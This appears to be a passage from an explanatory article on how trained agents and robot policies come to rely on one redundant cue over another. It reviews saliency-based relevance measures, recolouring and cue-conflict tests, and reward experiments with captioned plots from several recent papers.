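Training still produces a particular mixture. If each training step follows the gradient of the average reward, the tone's part of y grows in proportion to a_T² and the lamp's part in proportion to a_L². If the lamp's feature is three times as large as the tone's, the lamp gets nine tenths of the growth, and a robot that starts from zero ends up with 3.6 from the lamp and 0.4 from the tone. For a second robot with the feature sizes reversed, these numbers are reversed too. Both robots earn the same reward, but if the tone pointed left and the lamp right, the first would follow the lamp 96% of the time and the second would follow the tone just as often.

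Reliance also depends on which cue the robot learns first. The gradient contains the factor σ(y)(1 − σ(y)), which is 0.25 while the robot is guessing and about 0.018 once y reaches 4. If the robot has learned the tone well enough to reach y = 4 before someone installs the lamp, the learning signal for the lamp is only about a fourteenth of what it would have been at the start.

Reward affects which cue the robot relies on when the cues are not perfect copies. If the tone misleads in 5% of episodes, a robot that follows the lamp earns an average of 0.05 more per episode than one that follows the tone, so training weakly favors the lamp.

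Robot policies with nearly equal success rates can differ in which senses they rely on. The four imitation-trained policies that Zhang and colleagues tested all succeeded in 95% to 96% of attempts at the LIBERO tasks. Three of them changed their next action more when they lost the images than when they lost the joint state, but X-VLA did not. The policies have different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of this difference.

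### Adding up relevance for each sense

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked how agents' reliance on different inputs develops as they learn from reward. They computed saliency maps from saved copies of each network and added up the scores for each object or sense. They call this measure attention, although their agents have no attention layer.

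Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each one added. It repeats this down to the inputs. If q_ij is what neuron i adds to neuron j, the relevance of neuron i is

R_i = Σ_j ( q_ij / Σ_k q_kj ) R_j

where the inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed neuron j. If a camera neuron adds 0.6 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, and a joint-position neuron adds 0.2, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

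Beylier and colleagues apply this in two stages. They first calculate the relevance of each neuron in the last hidden layer and keep the most relevant ones, which together account for 90% of the total. They then trace each of these neurons back to the inputs and add up the relevance within each sense. For example, one neuron might have a relevance of 0.6 and draw 20% of its input from vision, while another has a relevance of 0.4 and draws 70% from vision. Vision's score is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for proprioception. The published scores are averages over 50 stored inputs.

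The stored inputs stay the same throughout training, so a change in the scores reflects a change in the network, not in what the agent sees. The method also roughly preserves total relevance from layer to layer, so a camera doesn't score higher merely because it has more pixels. But in the networks with several senses, relevance can be negative, and large positive and negative values within one sense may cancel out.

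At the fork, this method would give the lamp 90% and the tone 10% without requiring the two cues to conflict. It would not show how often the robot chooses correctly when one cue is missing, which is 97% of the time with the lamp alone (where y is 3.6) and 60% with the tone alone.

### Parking a car and pressing buttons

The agents with several senses control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm must reach a gamepad and use its joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, and the relevance of proprioception rose. As the reward came to depend on parking the car, relevance shifted to vision.

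This shift took place over millions of training steps, unlike the shift in the mining game, which happened within one episode. It makes sense for the task. The gamepad is always in the same place, so the arm can reach it without looking, but the agent has to see where the car is to park it. Vision and proprioception are therefore not redundant for the whole task.

Beylier and colleagues did not check the shift by removing a sense, though they could have blanked the camera for copies of the agent saved at different stages of training. If relevance reflects reliance, early copies should reach for the joystick about as well without the camera as with it, while late copies should reach it but fail to park.

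The other task comes closer to true redundancy. A screen shows a colour, and the arm has to press the matching one of four buttons within four seconds. The agent has to see the screen, but because the buttons never move, it can learn where they are and guide its arm by proprioception alone. Vision's relevance grew during training, but proprioception's remained higher.

To test whether the fixed positions were the reason, Beylier and colleagues trained a separate group of agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the buttons in the image had more relevance in these agents than in those trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, Cohen's d = −1.31, ten agents per group). The averages differ by 1.31 standard deviations, and the sign is negative because the fixed-button group comes first in the subtraction. If the scores follow a bell curve, an agent trained with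 moving buttons would have the higher score in about 82% of random pairings. The researchers call the test a paired t-test, but the reported numbers match a t-test for independent groups, which is appropriate because the agents were trained separately.

The agents with moving buttons scored far lower, averaging −4.5 (standard deviation 12.0) against 76.4 for the others. Beylier and colleagues attribute this to the harder task. But they therefore compared agents that had mastered their task with agents that had not. Relevance changes as agents learn, so some of the difference in relevance may come from the stage of learning and not from the movement of the buttons.

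A simpler, gradient-based saliency method gave a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that the reliance on proprioception "could be an instance of overfitting to redundant cues".

Nobody moved the buttons for an agent that had trained with fixed ones, though this would have been the most direct test and easy to run. If the arm had pressed the empty spot where the button used to be, that would have shown that the agent had learned the position and ignored the sight of the button. If the arm had followed the button, proprioception's higher relevance would have been misleading.

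### Recoloured bricks and a useless ball

The same paper has better evidence from games with only pictures, where the researchers did interfere with trained agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents on this game with each of four learning algorithms, using the same basic network. The bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO.

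The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks did not measurably affect any of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about 400 points on the normal game, much like A2C and PPO, so that score did not reveal its sensitivity to brick colour.

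The difference comes partly from how the algorithms use past experience. DQN and QR-DQN store old moments of play in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. With a larger buffer, the relevance of the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with new colours, although this effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Changing only how much old experience an agent stores can therefore change what it relies on, even when the reward stays the same.

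The researchers also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one, the second ball brought neither points nor penalties. Agents trained on it gave most relevance to the useful ball but still gave some to the useless one. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 trained agents 100 trials each in which both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents mostly went for the useful ball but sometimes for the useless one.

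Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, had already found this with a measure that averaged relevance over each object's pixels instead of adding it up, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two is used. One likely reason the agent still attends to the useless ball is that chasing it lowers the reward only when it makes the agent miss the other one. When the balls usually arrive far enough apart for the paddle to reach both, training does little to remove the habit.

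### How often anyone tests a saliency map

Beylier and colleagues designed these checks partly in response to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves. Only three of the claims (7%) came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments just collected more saliency maps. Nine claims used maps from attention mechanisms, and nobody had tested any of these.

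Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the game's state and letting the game redraw the picture. In Breakout, a gap in the bricks often has high saliency, which people have taken as a sign that the agent aims for it. If so, the saliency should move with the gap. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the gap became weaker or stronger depending on the gap's position, so the gap alone could not explain the saliency.

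The other two tests used Amidar, a game CASL also played. Measurements showed no real relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed to have higher saliency. Moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

The most troubling result concerned the displayed score, which was often as salient as the player's own figure, although the maze already shows how much the player has painted. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, so the agent had apparently come to rely on a largely redundant cue. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed, which shows that similar saliency can accompany quite different behaviour.

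Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. The newer work answers this objection much better for picture-only games than for tasks that involve several senses.

| Finding by Beylier and colleagues | Check on behaviour | Same trained agents? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN rely on the look of the bricks | recoloured the bricks | yes |
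| Pong agents retain some interest in a useless ball | made them choose between two balls | yes |
| Reliance moves from proprioception to vision in car parking | none | no test |
| Agents lean on proprioception when buttons are fixed | trained other agents with moving buttons | no |

Beylier and colleagues also report agreement between several saliency methods, but this is a weaker safeguard. Atrey and colleagues saw similar trends in Amidar with all three of their methods, so methods can agree and still be of little use for explaining behaviour.

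### Making the cues disagree

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) centers on the test that Beylier and colleagues left out, which sets one cue against another in a trained agent. Here the cues are the written instruction and the layout of the scene. The agents are robot policies trained by imitation, so the results concern what agents learn from demonstrations, not from reward.

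The experiment uses the same LIBERO tasks as the knockout and replacement tests. In the Goal tasks, which share one scene, only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object tasks, each target has its own set of surrounding objects, so the layout can also identify the task. Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene the same, gave the robot the instruction for another task possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed. They also tried replacing the instruction with scrambled letters or leaving it blank.

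| Policy | Followed a swapped instruction, Goal | Followed a swapped instruction, Object | Success with an unreadable instruction, Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on one group of tasks | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all groups | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when it was the only cue and ignored it when the layout was enough. When given a swapped instruction in an Object scene, it almost always carried out the task that belonged to the layout, even though the object named in the instruction was in view. The policy trained on all groups of tasks showed both behaviors, so the network could follow instructions but had learned to ignore them in scenes where they added no information.

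The π0.5 policy, by contrast, relied on both the instruction and the layout. When the two disagreed in the Object scenes, it followed the swapped instruction in 28% of episodes, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. Normal test episodes would never reveal this, because their instructions and layouts always agree.

People usually handle conflicting senses in another way, by giving each a weight that depends on its reliability. If a picture has a typical error of σ_p and a sentence a typical error of σ_s, the best weight on the picture is

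σ_s² / (σ_p² + σ_s²)

Ideally, a model weights each source by the inverse of its squared error, so the picture gets a weight of 0.8 when its error is 0.05 and the sentence's is 0.10. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models by asking them for the position of a marker that a picture and a sentence placed slightly differently. The weight on the picture rose when it should have, but only 11% to 82% as steeply as the ideal. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the middle of the range given in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture could therefore mean that a model ignored the picture most of the time and relied on it for the rest. Averages of attention weights over many episodes can mislead in the same way.

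### A cue that the robot never learned

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create redundancy on purpose. They trained the base OpenVLA model further on demonstrations of the ten Goal tasks, after painting a small square in the corner of every image from the outside camera. The square had a different colour for each task, so the robot could have identified the task without reading the instruction. If any cue that predicts the task can replace the instruction, this policy should have started to ignore it.

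After 15,005 training steps, the robot's policy had apparently learned almost nothing from the square, even though the square was always right during training. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the first policy did the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

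Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the base model could already use the instruction. This fits the arithmetic at the fork for a lamp that is added after the robot has mastered the tone. But the policy may instead have struggled to learn the colours at all, because the square covered less than 2% of the image and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Blanking the instruction in half of the training episodes would help decide between these explanations. If the policy then learned to use the square, it must have been capable of learning to use it all along.

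### When reward teaches a model to look

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran a similar experiment with reward, and the added cue did displace the original one. They trained a vision-language model to answer questions about plots of labelled points, such as what the lowest point's x-coordinate is, and rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format. The model does not act over many steps, so it is a simpler case than a robot or a game-playing agent.

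One version trained on the plots alone. A second also got a caption from which it could read the answer, and a third got a grey rectangle in place of each plot. Ye and colleagues then tested all three on real plots without captions. Each of these plots had 20 points, more than any in training.

| Input during training | Change in accuracy after 30 steps |
|---|---|
| plot | +0.323 |
| plot and caption | +0.120 |
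| grey rectangle | about zero |

The caption reduced the gain by nearly two thirds. The model with captions was earning a high reward by then, answering 97% to 99% of its training questions correctly, but it had learned much less about finding a point in a picture. Even with a caption in the test, it scored at most 0.655, below the roughly 0.75 that the model trained on plots alone reached without one.

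The caption and the coloured square probably had opposite effects because of what each model could already do. A pretrained language model can read an answer from text with little further training, while the meaning of a coloured square was new to OpenVLA. In both experiments, the model relied on the cue that was easier for it to use, whether or not the researchers had added it. The comparison is loose, since one experiment used reward and the other imitation, but it fits the idea that when either of two cues is enough for the task, a model learns to rely on the one its earlier training prepared it to use.

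Ye and colleagues also show that reward is a poor guide to when reliance has stopped changing. With plots alone, the training reward exceeded 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on the 20-point plots kept rising, from 0.740 at step 30 to 0.875 at step 100.

Reliance on a sense can also decline while scores improve. Ye and colleagues trained a smaller model on ordinary geometry problems for 400 steps, in two runs. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 0.175 to about 0.44, while its success at finding a named point and reading its position fell from 0.455 to about 0.41. On many of these problems, the model can earn reward with answers that don't depend much on the picture. In shorter runs, a model trained with grey rectangles in place of the pictures improved about half as much as one trained with the real pictures, when both were tested with real pictures.

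None of these experiments involves a learned attention layer, but they suggest how to examine one. In Amidar, the sound at a new junction largely repeats what the picture shows, so separately trained CASL agents might differ in how much they rely on it. Researchers could test this by playing the sound at old junctions to several agents and to copies of them saved throughout training. If agents with similar scores reacted differently to the sound, it would be worth comparing their attention plots to see whether the weights reflect this difference in reliance.
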